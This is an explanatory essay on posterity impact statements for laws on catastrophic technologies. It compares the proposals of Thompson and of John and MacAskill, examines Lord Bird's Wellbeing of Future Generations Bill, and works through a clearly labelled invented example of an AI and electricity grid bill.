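# Posterity impact statements for laws on AI and other catastrophic technologies

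## What a posterity impact statement is meant to do

A posterity impact statement is a published assessment of how a proposed law would affect future generations, which the law's proposers would have to write and defend. For example, a bill that licensed private laboratories to make viruses more contagious for research would need one, because a single escape could do damage that outlasts everyone who voted on the bill. The political theorist Dennis Thompson first suggested these statements in *Democracy in Time* (2005) and developed the idea in *Representing Future Generations* (2010). The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill argued for a much broader version in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021). The two proposals differ considerably in what they would require a government to write down.

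### The problem

Short-termism is the tendency of governments to give too little weight to effects beyond the next few years. Elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead, according to John and MacAskill, and estimates of a law's cost typically stop between a few years and a decade out. Short-termism can be expensive. In *Political Institutions for the Future*, the political philosopher Simon Caney reports Healy and Malhotra's finding that after Hurricane Katrina citizens paid 15 times more for post-disaster work than preparation would have cost.

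In the Katrina case, though, the public that spent too little on preparation also paid for the repairs. Thompson regards that sort of mistake as mainly a failure of prudence, and one can argue people out of it by pointing to their own later interests. He uses "presentism" only for a bias in the laws towards present over future generations. This bias benefits present people and harms future people, who have no vote because most of them do not exist yet. Posterity impact statements are meant to address this bias, which appeals to self-interest cannot correct.

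John and MacAskill sort the causes of short-termism into three groups, a scheme they take from Caney and from González-Ricoy and Gosseries.

The most obvious cause is lack of knowledge. A minister who doubts that a distant benefit will ever arrive gives it less weight. John and MacAskill consider this rational, though better information would reduce the doubt. They are more critical of judging a new danger by the last one. For example, they say officials may have assumed that COVID-19 would behave like SARS and MERS, when they could have based their forecasts on the new virus's own reproduction number and fatality rate.

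Even a perfectly informed politician may lack the motive to protect future people. People tend to prefer a benefit that comes sooner just because it comes sooner, which economists call pure time preference. They also favour themselves, their families and their communities, and those communities don't include people living in the twenty-third century. Thompson uses US Social Security, the public pension scheme, as an example of a majority favouring its own interests. It creates tax obligations for younger people, including children who are not yet citizens, to support those who are old today, and he argues that the young cannot expect a proportionate return.

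Institutional incentives can also keep a politician who both knows and cares from acting. Geese and Sullivan-Thomsett (2026) found that British members of parliament were significantly less willing to advocate decarbonisation when doing so risked losing them votes in their own constituencies. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, cite the study as evidence of how four- and five-year terms affect what parliamentarians are willing to advocate.

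A posterity impact statement most directly addresses the lack of knowledge about a bill's long-term effects. Somebody has to work out what the bill would do in forty years and publish the answer where the opposing party can criticize it. The statement also changes incentives at the proposal stage, because proposing a bill with bad long-term effects becomes more likely to bring embarrassment or a formal penalty. It does not change the date of the next election or the next government's power to undo what this one promised.

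A posterity impact statement does little to make politicians care about future people. Caney, defending his own package of reforms, argues that politicians' motives may not need to change, and his argument applies just as well to the statement. Politicians dislike looking ill-prepared, so a duty to justify themselves in public gives them a self-interested reason to consider the long term. He adds that a compulsory question makes someone responsible for a distant problem, which is then harder to put off. This is psychologically plausible, but it assumes an audience that punishes bad answers. The obvious audience is the voters, and John and MacAskill acknowledge that they also tend to judge politicians on recent and visible results.

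### The environmental impact statement

Posterity impact statements are modeled on the environmental impact statement, which the United States introduced in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The act was the first federal statute to use the "impact statement" approach, according to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, an entry in a government sourcebook.

John and MacAskill describe how such systems typically work, drawing on examples from North America, Europe and Australia. A trigger, such as a likely effect on water or a heritage site, makes the assessment compulsory. Whoever is planning the action must then report on its environmental effects and commit to a plan for reducing the harm. If the report is inaccurate or the planner abandons the plan, a court can hold the planner liable for the environmental damage.

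The American law is weaker than that description. In U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), the text as amended up to July 2025, the trigger is any proposal for legislation or other major federal action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". A federal agency that foresees a significant effect must write a full statement. If it expects no significant effect, or cannot tell, it normally writes a shorter environmental assessment, which either explains why no full statement is necessary or concludes that one is. The full statement has to cover:

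- the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects
- the adverse effects that nobody can avoid if the proposal goes ahead
- a reasonable range of alternatives, including the harm that might follow from doing nothing
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity
- any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

The agency must consult other agencies with relevant expertise, ask the public for comments and publish the result, normally in no more than 150 pages and within two years.

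That list contains no plan to reduce harm, and the section sets no damages for a bad report. An agency can describe every harm accurately and still proceed. Lawsuits give the duty most of its force, which is why access to the courts is now in dispute. The US Senate passed a permitting bill on November 19, 2026 (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). It would tighten the timetable for these reviews, and critics fear that narrower court access would weaken scrutiny (Jones, 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*).

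The American statute already addresses posterity. Congress described each generation as "trustee of the environment for succeeding generations", and the last two items on the list concern what the present leaves behind. The statute requires impact statements for legislative proposals, but only federal agencies have to write them, so a bill that a senator drafts alone needs none. John and MacAskill's plan would close this gap by requiring legislators to write posterity impact statements, and it would extend the subject from the environment to everything else.

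### Thompson's version: protecting the power to decide

Thompson starts from the democratic principle that citizens bound by a law should have a voice in making it. People not yet born will live under many of today's laws but cannot have a say in them, and the effects may be irreversible by the time they can vote. So he proposes trustees to speak for them, either an independent commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens. The trustees are loosely modeled on the Tribune of the Plebs in the Roman Republic, an office outside ordinary politics that defended a class with no other representation.

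The trustees would require a government to issue a posterity impact statement justifying any adverse effect its actions might have on "the democratic capacities of future citizens". Thompson means their ability to reach informed collective decisions and hold officials to account. The government would have to show that the action was necessary to carry out the will of current citizens, and that no alternative less restrictive of future citizens could achieve the same end at reasonable cost. It would then defend the statement before an independent authority, perhaps the trustees themselves.

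Suppose a bill fixed the rules for virus laboratories for fifty years and barred later parliaments from amending them. The government might say that investors need stability. It would then have to explain why the rules must last fifty years if a ten-year licence with a vote on renewal would satisfy investors nearly as well. Thompson expects most of the benefit to come before any hearing, since officials who know they will be questioned on behalf of future generations should draft bills differently from the start.

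The statement itself carries no penalty. The trustees would also have other powers, including the power to halt an action temporarily, subject to court review, and the power to make the government pay compensation into a fund for repairing the democratic process. Thompson describes the whole list as "merely speculative gestures, not concrete proposals".

He keeps the scope so narrow because we know little about what future people will want. They may not care about national parks, he argues, and in the far future they may not need renewable fuels. He concedes that some guesses are safe, since no one will want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. But a long list of guesses is a poor basis for policy. Whatever future people want, they will need some way of deciding on it together, so our uncertainty about their wants is also a reason to protect that process.

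The narrow scope also avoids the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. A person born two centuries into a wasteful energy policy cannot complain that the policy made her worse off, because without it she would not exist. A duty to hand on a working democracy does not depend on harm to any particular person.

Thompson gives two answers to the question of how much democratic capacity one generation must hand on, and does not choose between them. The modest answer adapts John Locke's rule that people who take land must leave "enough and as good" for others. It requires that future citizens have at least as much control over their decisions as present citizens have over theirs. The demanding answer requires each generation to maximise its successors' control, up to the point where its own begins to shrink.

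Caney points out that Thompson's test leaves aside civil rights and social, economic and environmental justice. A law could leave our descendants poorer and sicker, and the government would not have to justify it as long as they could still govern themselves. The objection is fair, though it has less force for the very worst outcomes. Thompson says that democratic capacity depends on robust social and political institutions, so the test would cover a pandemic severe enough to bring down a state, but it might not cover one that killed many people and left parliament still sitting.

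### John and MacAskill's version: all long-run effects

John and MacAskill begin from the welfare of future people. As longtermists, they hold that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority. They argue that if humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years ahead of it, and future people will probably outnumber us by thousands or millions to one. Those people have the same moral value as anyone alive today, so improving civilisation's course matters enormously. Governments, which together spend over $25 trillion a year, are well placed to do it.

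On that view, a statement limited to democratic capacities would seem oddly narrow. John and MacAskill want one for all proposed legislation with significant effects beyond the ordinary policy window of two to four years. They want it to cover good effects as well as bad, since a bill's opponents have an incentive to hide the good ones. They do not cite Thompson. The precedent they name is Lord Bird's bill in the British parliament, whose long title, in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, includes the phrase "publishing future generations impact assessments". In the version that John and MacAskill quote, these assessments looked at least 25 years ahead, but the duty fell on public bodies changing their policy or spending, and the bill was not a law in force. Averchenkova and colleagues report a newer and closer parallel in Kenya, which is considering a legislative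 tool for intergenerational impact assessments.

The statement is one of four reforms in the chapter, alongside government research institutes that study long-term trends, permanent citizens' assemblies with a mandate to represent future generations, and a second legislative chamber devoted to those generations. John and MacAskill call the chamber speculative. They class the statement with the moderate reforms, which governments could adopt immediately and which a later government is less likely to repeal. They also write that strong evidence supports the moderate reforms, but for the statement they offer only the spread of environmental assessments and the existence of Lord Bird's bill. This is evidence that legislatures can tolerate such duties, but it does not show that an account of distant effects has ever changed a law.

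| | Thompson | John and MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | Adverse effects of government action on future citizens' democratic capacities | All significant effects of proposed legislation beyond two to four years, good and bad |
| Who judges | An independent authority, perhaps the trustees for future generations | The opposing party and the public; formal sanctions would need an official enforcer, whom they do not name |
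| What follows | A public defence of the action; the trustees hold separate powers to suspend it or demand compensation | Embarrassment and lost votes, or formal sanctions such as an insurance premium for expected damage |

Thompson treats ignorance about a bill's distant effects as a reason to assess less, but John and MacAskill disagree. They would ignore a distant effect only when there is no reason to think it more likely under the bill than under the alternative. Otherwise, they want people to find out more.

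Thompson's doubts about future tastes matter less for laws on technologies that could kill a great many people than they do for national parks. Whatever their tastes, people in 2200 would rather not inherit the aftermath of an engineered plague. It is harder to know whether a particular licensing bill makes the escape of a virus more or less likely. Thompson raises that difficulty too, but his narrow scope does little to relieve it. A government would need to estimate the chance of an escape before it could estimate either the danger to democratic institutions or the number of deaths.

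## Drafting the requirement: triggers, authors, time horizon and penalties

A government will seldom volunteer such an estimate, so a law has to require it. The drafter must decide when the duty applies, who writes the statement, how far ahead it covers and what happens if the author writes it badly. John and MacAskill discuss these choices in a few paragraphs, and Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill sets them out as clauses.

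### Lord Bird's bill

The *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* is a bill by John Bird, who sits in the UK House of Lords without a party. Clause 11 of the July 2022 text applies when a public body proposes a change in "public expenditure, taxation or policy", including a new law. The body must publish either a future generations impact assessment, which covers the proposal's likely effect on the body's own "wellbeing objectives", or a statement "setting out its reasons for concluding that it does not need" one. If the assessment finds an adverse effect, the body must also publish a plan to mitigate it.

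Each body sets its own wellbeing objectives, under national goals that ministers adopt after a public consultation. A department with no objective about pandemics could therefore assess a bill on virus laboratories and truthfully report that the bill would not affect its objectives.

Baroness Jones introduced the bill for Bird in October 2019, and the MP Caroline Lucas took a version to the House of Commons in March 2020. It had sponsors from all the major parties but no government support, according to Thomas (2020), in *Back to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*. Bird's own January 2020 version reached second reading, the first full debate, before the session ended (Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2019-21*). He tried again in 2021, and the Lords gave the bill its third and final reading on 4 February 2022 (FDSD's *The Wellbeing of Future Generations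 Bill*, 2022). They sent it to the Commons, but it did not become law. Bird reintroduced it on 8 July 2022, and that attempt never left the Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022).

The long title of UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020) includes a single commissioner for future generations, a duty on companies to consider their effect on national wellbeing, and conditions on public service contracts. By 2022 a commission had replaced the commissioner, and the long title no longer mentioned companies or contracts. The newer text added a regular forecasting report and a minister in each department with a duty to future generations. The impact assessment remained throughout. John and MacAskill quote an early version with the same opt-out. The 2022 clause names taxation and legislative proposals as well as spending and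 policy.

In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office said that existing laws already encouraged long-term thinking and that it had "reservations about the broad scope" of the Commons versions of the bill, which would have made impact assessments compulsory. It also said that the government does not carry out impact assessments for private members' bills (those from individual legislators) unless it intends to support them, so it did not assess this one.

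### The trigger

John and MacAskill suggest that the duty could apply to every proposal, or only when a minority of legislators votes for a statement or a court orders one.

A universal duty is attractive because nobody has to decide whether a bill affects posterity. Under a narrower duty, that decision may fall to the person who would have to prepare the impact statement. John and MacAskill cite Bird's bill as an example of a universal duty, but it is universal only in that every public body must publish something, which can be a statement of its reasons for opting out. Clause 11 sets no standard for those reasons, so a department could use the same paragraph each time.

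Critics of the bill warned that assessments would slow public purchasing and make it harder to respond quickly to a new danger. Supporters replied that a department could use the opt-out and explain why. That answer is reasonable for a change to parking charges but bad for a bill on virus laboratories, where the department most likely to want the exemption may be the one promoting the research. A drafter could keep the opt-out for ordinary proposals and remove it for a list of catastrophic technologies.

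A minority trigger lets legislators choose the bills that deserve attention. In *Constitutional Experiments*, the philosopher Ekeli (2009) describes how such a right might work through a submajority rule, which lets a fixed minority change what happens next, however everyone else votes. Under his proposal, one-third of legislators could postpone the final vote on a bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it. The referendum would be held one to two years later, to give voters time to learn about the issue.

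The minority would first have to present a plausible case that the bill could seriously harm posterity. The burden of proof would then shift to the legislators who deny it. If enough of them objected (Ekeli suggests 10%), they could take the dispute to a constitutional court, which could refuse the delay if it found the case unconvincing. The minority could make the majority wait and argue for the bill, but could not defeat it.

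The obvious abuse is for an opposition to feign concern for posterity whenever it dislikes a bill. Ekeli replies that a cynical demand may still produce a useful debate, that a convincing case about future harm is hard to invent, and that voters may punish a party for obstruction. The last reply is the weakest, since a party's own voters often want it to obstruct.

Ekeli designed his rule to delay laws, so a drafter who wants only an impact statement can use a milder version. Writing a statement might hold up a bill for a few weeks, so abuse of the rule would do less damage. The requirement to show serious harm should also be looser, because a minority can hardly prove harm before anyone has studied the bill.

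Even so, Ekeli's replies do not address the fact that a minority trigger depends on disagreement among people alive now. When all the large parties agree to benefit present voters at the expense of later ones, as they might over pensions, nobody asks for a statement. Thompson worried most about these cases. A minority vote therefore works better as a way to override an opt-out than as the only trigger.

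John and MacAskill mention the court order without explaining who could apply for one or when. A court does not need votes to act, so it could order a statement even when the parties agree. However, it would have to intervene while the legislature was still debating the bill, and judges have no special skill in forecasting. Ekeli accepts that even the narrower role he proposes for courts would give them some power over policy.

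### The author

John and MacAskill propose that legislators write the statements. Legislators can still change a bill, so the work of assessing it and the embarrassment of reporting its faults may lead them to improve it. But they also have a strong incentive to be optimistic about the bill's effects, and a senator with a small staff may be unable to assess one on a subject like engineered viruses.

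Bird gives the job to public bodies, which have more staff and data. But clause 4 excludes both Houses of Parliament and anyone "exercising functions in connection with proceedings in Parliament". A government department would therefore have to assess its legislative proposals, but an individual member's bill, such as Bird's own, would need no assessment. He partly fills the gap with a joint committee of six peers and six MPs, who could examine any bill for its long-term effects and propose amendments, although nobody would have to write an assessment for them to examine.

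Critics of John and MacAskill's chapter consider it naive about politicians' incentives. They ask whether posterity statements would do more to improve the distant future or to help people block projects for short-term reasons. Environmental impact statements already have this problem, even though people can often check their forecasts within a few years, whereas nobody now in office will be alive to check a forecast for 2200.

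John agrees that people have often used environmental assessments to delay projects on spurious grounds, and he considers this the hardest objection to answer. His partial reply is that a national legislature has fewer proposals to assess than local authorities do, and far more money to assess them accurately. The two philosophers also considered giving the task to an independent, non-partisan research body, which would take it away from politicians who wanted to obstruct. They left that idea out of the chapter, and John remains unsure what would work.

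There is some evidence that legislators value this kind of help. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. John and MacAskill cite a 1990 survey in which 91% of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful, though Congress later abolished the office.

Someone also has to appoint an independent author. Ekeli discusses a proposal by Tine Stein for an ecological council that could delay harmful laws. The legislature would elect its members for single nine-year terms, so they wouldn't have to worry about re-election. Ekeli objects that the parties would reproduce their blocs inside the council, and would try harder the more power it had. John and MacAskill suggest letting professional associations choose the researchers. This reduces politicians' influence but gives some to the professions, and an association of virologists, for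 example, might not be neutral about virus research.

It seems best for the sponsor and an independent body to divide the work. The sponsor should sign the statement and defend it in debate, because otherwise the soft pressure that John and MacAskill rely on would fall on no one in particular. The independent body should publish a short review of the statement and help members who lack the staff to write a statement themselves. An opposition could still exploit the process to delay a bill, but it would have to argue against a published review by people who do not gain from delay.

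### The time horizon

Clause 11 requires public bodies to consider the effect on "all future generations", including "at least 25 years" from publication. This time horizon is much longer than usual. Bird (2022), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* compares it with the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies, which looked only two years ahead.

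The 25-year horizon is a minimum, but an official with a deadline and no penalty for stopping there will probably look no further. The assessment would then cover only the first 25 years in the life of a child born on the day it was published. John and MacAskill observe that short budget windows encourage politicians to push costs just beyond the window. A 25-year window would similarly encourage them to push harms just beyond year 25. For example, if a virus laboratory's containment system were likely to fail after 40 years, the assessment could leave the failure out.

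John and MacAskill want posterity impact statements to have no end date and to use a zero rate of pure time preference. Their rule is correct in principle, because a later death matters as much as an earlier one. But if the rule were a legal duty, nobody could tell when a statement was complete. A cautious official might add pages of speculation about the year 3000, and a hostile lawyer could always name an effect that the statement missed.

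A drafter can set different requirements for different time periods. The statement could describe all significant effects in detail for the first 25 years. After that, it would cover only effects that later generations could not reverse, with no end date. For example, it would omit effects on laboratory jobs in 2070 but include an escaped virus that became permanently established in humans.

### The penalty

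John and MacAskill use "soft liability" to mean the embarrassment and lost votes a sponsor can suffer for a harmful bill. It needs no new enforcer, but it works only if an opponent reads the posterity impact statement and voters care.

Hard liability uses formal sanctions, such as requiring legislators to pay the insurance premium for a bill's expected damage. John and MacAskill would let expected benefits offset expected costs, so that a bill with good long-term effects would not look expensive just because it also had some bad ones.

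Suppose a bill raised the chance of a disastrous laboratory escape by one in a thousand, and the escape would do £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be £1 billion, or about £1.5 million for each of the 650 members of the House of Commons. Legislators could not pay that themselves. If the state paid for them, the premium would fall on taxpayers and the bill's sponsor would bear little of it.

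Private insurers could not easily set the price either. They price fire insurance from the records of many earlier fires, but no such records exist for engineered pandemics or an AI catastrophe. An insurer might also not survive the event it insured against. A public forecaster is a better candidate. Bird's bill would have required the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK's official economic forecasts, to estimate the likelihood of "total economic collapse". But setting a premium requires estimating how much one bill changes that likelihood, which is harder.

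The offset also tempts sponsors to claim many benefits in order to reduce the premium, so the same independent body would have to estimate both harms and benefits. Even with the offset, a legislator who proposes an imperfect law on virus laboratories might owe a premium, while one who leaves dangerous laboratories unregulated would owe nothing. Anyone pricing a bill should at least compare it with the likely results of doing nothing.

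Bird's bill contains a different hard penalty. A court could fine a public body an amount set by ministerial regulations, and the money would go to the new Future Generations Commission. The fine would be easier to collect than an insurance premium, but it would mostly move money between public bodies. The court clauses apply to a body's duties to set and meet wellbeing objectives and to respond to the commission's recommendations. They do not mention clause 11, which covers impact assessments. A department that never wrote an assessment would therefore face no clear penalty, although one that ignored an existing assessment might be in breach, because it must take relevant assessments into account when pursuing its objectives. In his notes, Bird describes the court's power more broadly, as covering a body's obligations "under the Bill".

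For now, soft liability is the only kind of liability a legislature could realistically adopt for distant harms. A formal sanction makes more sense for failing to publish a statement at all, because a court can establish that failure without making predictions.

### Rewording the clause

Clause 3 of Bird's bill defines the "future generations principle" as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Critics argue that a court could read "without compromising" as an absolute test. A project that did slight harm later would then fail even if it brought enormous benefits now. On a very strict reading, even a project that made future people much better off overall would fail if it left them slightly worse off in one respect.

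Supporters reply that the phrase is widely familiar and comes from the United Nations' 1987 definition of sustainable development. They add that vague language can help a law adapt, and that ministers would issue guidance on it. The bill's wording is a better defence. A body need only act in a way that "seeks to ensure" the result, and it must balance short-term and long-term needs under clause 7 and reach an "overall" conclusion under clause 11. An absolute reading is therefore unlikely. Still, the critics are right that a drafter should not leave the question to a judge when one sentence could settle it.

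The other criticism is that no operative clause mentions existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Bird's notes mention it, but they are not part of the bill. Clause 16 comes closest, by providing for a government report after each election on "high-impact, low-probability risks" and "global risks" over at least 25 years. A supporter who worked on that clause says that researchers on existential risk advised using "global risks", apparently because "existential risk" might put people off. That may have been sensible politics. However, clause 11 never refers to the clause 16 report, so an assessment could satisfy clause 11 without discussing catastrophe.

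Supporters also point out that they never expected this draft to become law. Bird's staff adapted it from the Welsh Act of 2015 without help from government lawyers, and included many ideas to attract allies. The 2022 text is still called an Act of 2021 in one place. These circumstances excuse the drafting, but the text would need changes before it could work as law.

The exemption for security and defence in clause 11 removes the whole duty to publish, which could exclude military AI and research on biological defence. Clause 16 has a narrower exemption that lets ministers leave out only the sensitive material, and clause 11 could do the same.

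A replacement for clause 11 might read as follows:

1. The sponsor of a bill must publish a posterity impact statement before the first full debate.
2. The sponsor may instead publish reasons for not writing one, unless the bill concerns a listed catastrophic technology or one-third of the members of either House request a statement.
3. The statement must compare the bill with leaving the law unchanged and with at least one other option.
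4. It must list expected benefits and harms to future generations separately, and may conclude that the benefits justify the harms.
5. It must state whether the bill makes human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation more or less likely, and give this finding separately from the overall balance.
6. It must cover significant effects for 25 years, and irreversible effects without any time limit.
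7. The sponsor may withhold material that would endanger national security, but must show it to the joint committee in private.

Item 4 permits weighing costs against benefits, which the phrase "without compromising" left in doubt. Without item 5, a sponsor could use that weighing to hide a small increase in the chance of extinction behind a large forecast of economic growth.

The list of technologies in item 2 would soon go out of date if only a new Act could change it. Bird's bill lets a minister change the definition of a public body by regulation, after consulting the commission, and a drafter could allow changes to the list in the same way. This power would also let a minister remove technologies, so removal should require a vote in both Houses.

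## Writing a statement for a law on advanced AI

Advanced AI would belong on any list of catastrophic technologies, but nobody appears to have published a posterity impact statement for an AI bill. People who work on AI governance have taken up the concern for future generations, but their work mostly doesn't involve these statements.

*Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024) is the first empirical study of lawyers who work to prevent human extinction. It draws on 53 interviews in this community, whose members regard AI as the leading danger. It lists mandatory impact assessments among the proposals for regulating AI, alongside licences, audits and insurance. It also describes the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a US law of December 2022 that requires federal agencies to assess and reduce the risk of extinction. That duty concerns the dangers themselves, so a legislator can still propose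 an AI bill without assessing the bill.

Other authors want institutions that look further ahead. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) suggests giving an AI governance body "a mandate beyond election cycles", on the model of commissioners for future generations. In *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a brief for the Stimson Center, Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo (2025) start from the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact, which the United Nations adopted together in September 2024. They observe that nobody had tried to combine the two texts and propose an international foresight network on AI to help do it, but they do not ask legislators to assess individual laws.

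The closest thing to a posterity impact statement may be *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposed procedure for assessing AI systems. It treats effects "across future generations (over 60 years)" as a major risk factor. But it assesses AI systems rather than laws, so it would not help a parliament compare two bills.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill himself said he was pessimistic about longtermist institutions, and called the possibility that interest groups would exploit them "potentially a devastating worry". He would rather start with narrow measures, such as compulsory liability insurance for dangerous biology laboratories.

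### Assessing a model and assessing a law

Developer risk assessments, in which an AI company reports on the dangers of its own model, are far more common. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model.

No equivalent federal law is in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal proposals as of December 4, 2026. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the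 government could block dangerous models.

A company could complete all those evaluations without anyone asking whether the law was a good idea. An evaluation might show that a model can help design a virus, but it would not show whether licensing drives research abroad or whether the regulator will still be competent in 2060. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) argues for the SAFE AI Act on grounds of public safety, infrastructure and national security, but does not estimate the Act's effects over several decades. John and MacAskill's proposal would require its sponsors to produce such an estimate.

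Dickinson (2026) gives a reason to want that estimate in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established companies and suppress experiments. An AI law can do lasting damage even if parts of this history are wrong.

### When legislators do nothing

If the duty falls only on the sponsors of new bills, nobody has to write a statement about the effects of doing nothing, even if the absence of a law leads to a disaster. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

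A legislature could close the gap with a regular review. Every two years, say, the government would publish a statement for each listed technology, comparing existing law with the main proposals before the legislature. Yusuf and colleagues suggest something similar at the international level, where a council would illustrate "scenarios based on decisions made or lack thereof". The review would work even if nobody had drafted a bill. It would also allow for Dickinson's view, since the government could conclude that existing law was the best option.

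Repeal is partly covered already, because a bill that repeals a law is still a bill. But a law can also expire, or a minister can withdraw the regulations that give it force. The trigger should cover both, as well as short suspensions. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, but in June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Three years falls inside the two-to-four-year window that John and MacAskill treat as ordinary, so a sponsor could claim that no statement was necessary, even if a company released something irreversible in the second year.

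### An invented bill

The bill and all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government proposes a Frontier AI and Electricity Bill. The first part requires a licence for powerful new models and a waiting period between generations. The second part, which the AI companies requested in return, lets a licensed AI system run the national grid without trained human operators in reserve.

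**Baseline.** The author first describes what would happen without the bill, including changes that might happen anyway, such as grid companies dismissing their operators. Suppose the chance of a grid accident that kills 1 million people in 100 years' time is 0.2% under existing law and 0.3% under the bill. The bill adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, so an opponent who blamed it for the full 0.3% would overstate its effect by a factor of three.

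**Causal paths.** Next the author explains where the difference comes from, so that a critic can attack a particular step:

- The bill has a 50% chance of eliminating reserve crews that would otherwise have survived.
- The AI system has a 2% chance of failing across the whole country at the relevant time.
- If it fails and there are no crews, there is a 10% chance that a million people die whom the crews would have saved.

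Multiplying the three gives 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. A statement also needs to cover paths that don't involve accidents. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives a useful checklist of five areas: scientific progress, conflict and cooperation, power and inequality, the ways societies form beliefs and solve problems, and the values that guide humanity. For this bill, licensing might entrench the largest companies (power and inequality), and the waiting period might affect an international race (conflict and cooperation).

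**Probabilities.** The expected loss is the added probability times the number of deaths, or 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths. This is an average over possible outcomes, and by far the most likely number of deaths from this path is zero.

The author cannot know that the added risk is 0.1 points. If careful estimates range from 0.001 points to 1 point, the expected loss ranges from 10 deaths to 10,000. Disagreements this large are normal in the field. Bliss reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, while MacAskill suggests less than 1%. Researchers who give such estimates warn that their figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Others doubt the arguments behind the estimates. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if leading arguments for existential risk from AI fail, problems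 such as poverty and climate change become relatively more attractive to work on.

Averaging the estimates would hide how widely they differ. If 0.001, 0.1 and 1 point seem equally likely, the average loss is 3,670 deaths, and almost all of it comes from the most pessimistic estimate. The statement should therefore give the whole range and name the people who made the lowest and highest estimates.

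**Discounting.** At a yearly discount rate *r*, *D* deaths *t* years from now count as *D* / (1 + *r*)^*t* deaths today. At 3.5% a year, 1,000 expected deaths 100 years from now count as about 32. At the same rate, one death today outweighs 29 million deaths 500 years from now.

John and MacAskill set the rate of pure time preference at zero but accept discounting for uncertainty. For example, if each year brings a 2% chance that a later government permanently restores the crews, the arrangement has a 13% chance of lasting a century, and the expected loss falls from 1,000 deaths to about 133. But the statement's author must check that the original figure of 0.1 points did not already allow for this, or the statement will discount twice for the same uncertainty.

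Economists also discount future money because people may be richer later, when an extra pound would matter less to them. That is a good reason to discount the cost of repairing the grid, but not to discount deaths, since being killed is no less bad for a rich person.

So far the statement has covered only the bill's second part. Suppose the licences slow a dangerous race between AI developers, and this reduces the chance of a different accident, which would kill a million people in 20 years, by 0.05 percentage points. This would save 500 expected lives.

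| Expected deaths | No discounting | 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Added by the grid accident, in 100 years | 1,000 | 32 |
| Avoided by slowing the race, in 20 years | 500 | 251 |
| Net effect of the bill | 500 more | 219 fewer |

With the same forecasts, the bill does harm at one discount rate and good at the other. The law should therefore fix the rate in advance, so that a sponsor can't choose the one that gives the desired verdict. The verdict also depends on the forecasts. If the licences reduced the risk by 0.3 points, they would save 3,000 lives and the bill would do good at both rates. If they slowed only domestic companies while foreign rivals caught up, the race might become more dangerous, and the 500 lives would then be counted as lost instead of saved.

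**Mitigation.** The author then looks for a change that would reduce the harm but keep the benefit. Requiring grid companies to keep reserve crews, and to practise running the grid by hand every year, might cut the probability of the first step in the causal path from 50% to 5%. The grid accident would then add 100 expected deaths. The amended bill would save 400 lives on balance without discounting and 248 with it, so the choice of discount rate would no longer determine whether the bill saves lives on balance. Amendments like this are probably the most valuable result of writing a statement. The sponsor would still have to report what the crews cost.

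### Who counts

The calculation also depends on whether people who would never be born count as a loss. Suppose the million victims would otherwise have had 500,000 more children. Counting those children adds 500 to the original expected loss of 1,000, and counting their descendants adds more.

When a law affects the risk of extinction, the choice of whether to count people who would never exist can matter more than everything else in the statement. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths. Even if future people would outnumber us by only a thousand to one, counting them raises the expected loss to about 8 million lives. One can value future people as highly as John and MacAskill do and still deny that someone who is never conceived loses anything. A legislature should not leave this choice to whichever official writes the statement.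 The official could report deaths and missing future lives separately, so that readers can see how much of the case depends on each.

Thompson's narrow scope avoids the non-identity problem, but the problem returns once a statement counts deaths. If the grid accident happened a century after the bill passed, most of the people it would kill might never have been born without the bill. A statement that counted only people the bill had made worse off could therefore report almost no victims from an accident that killed a million people.

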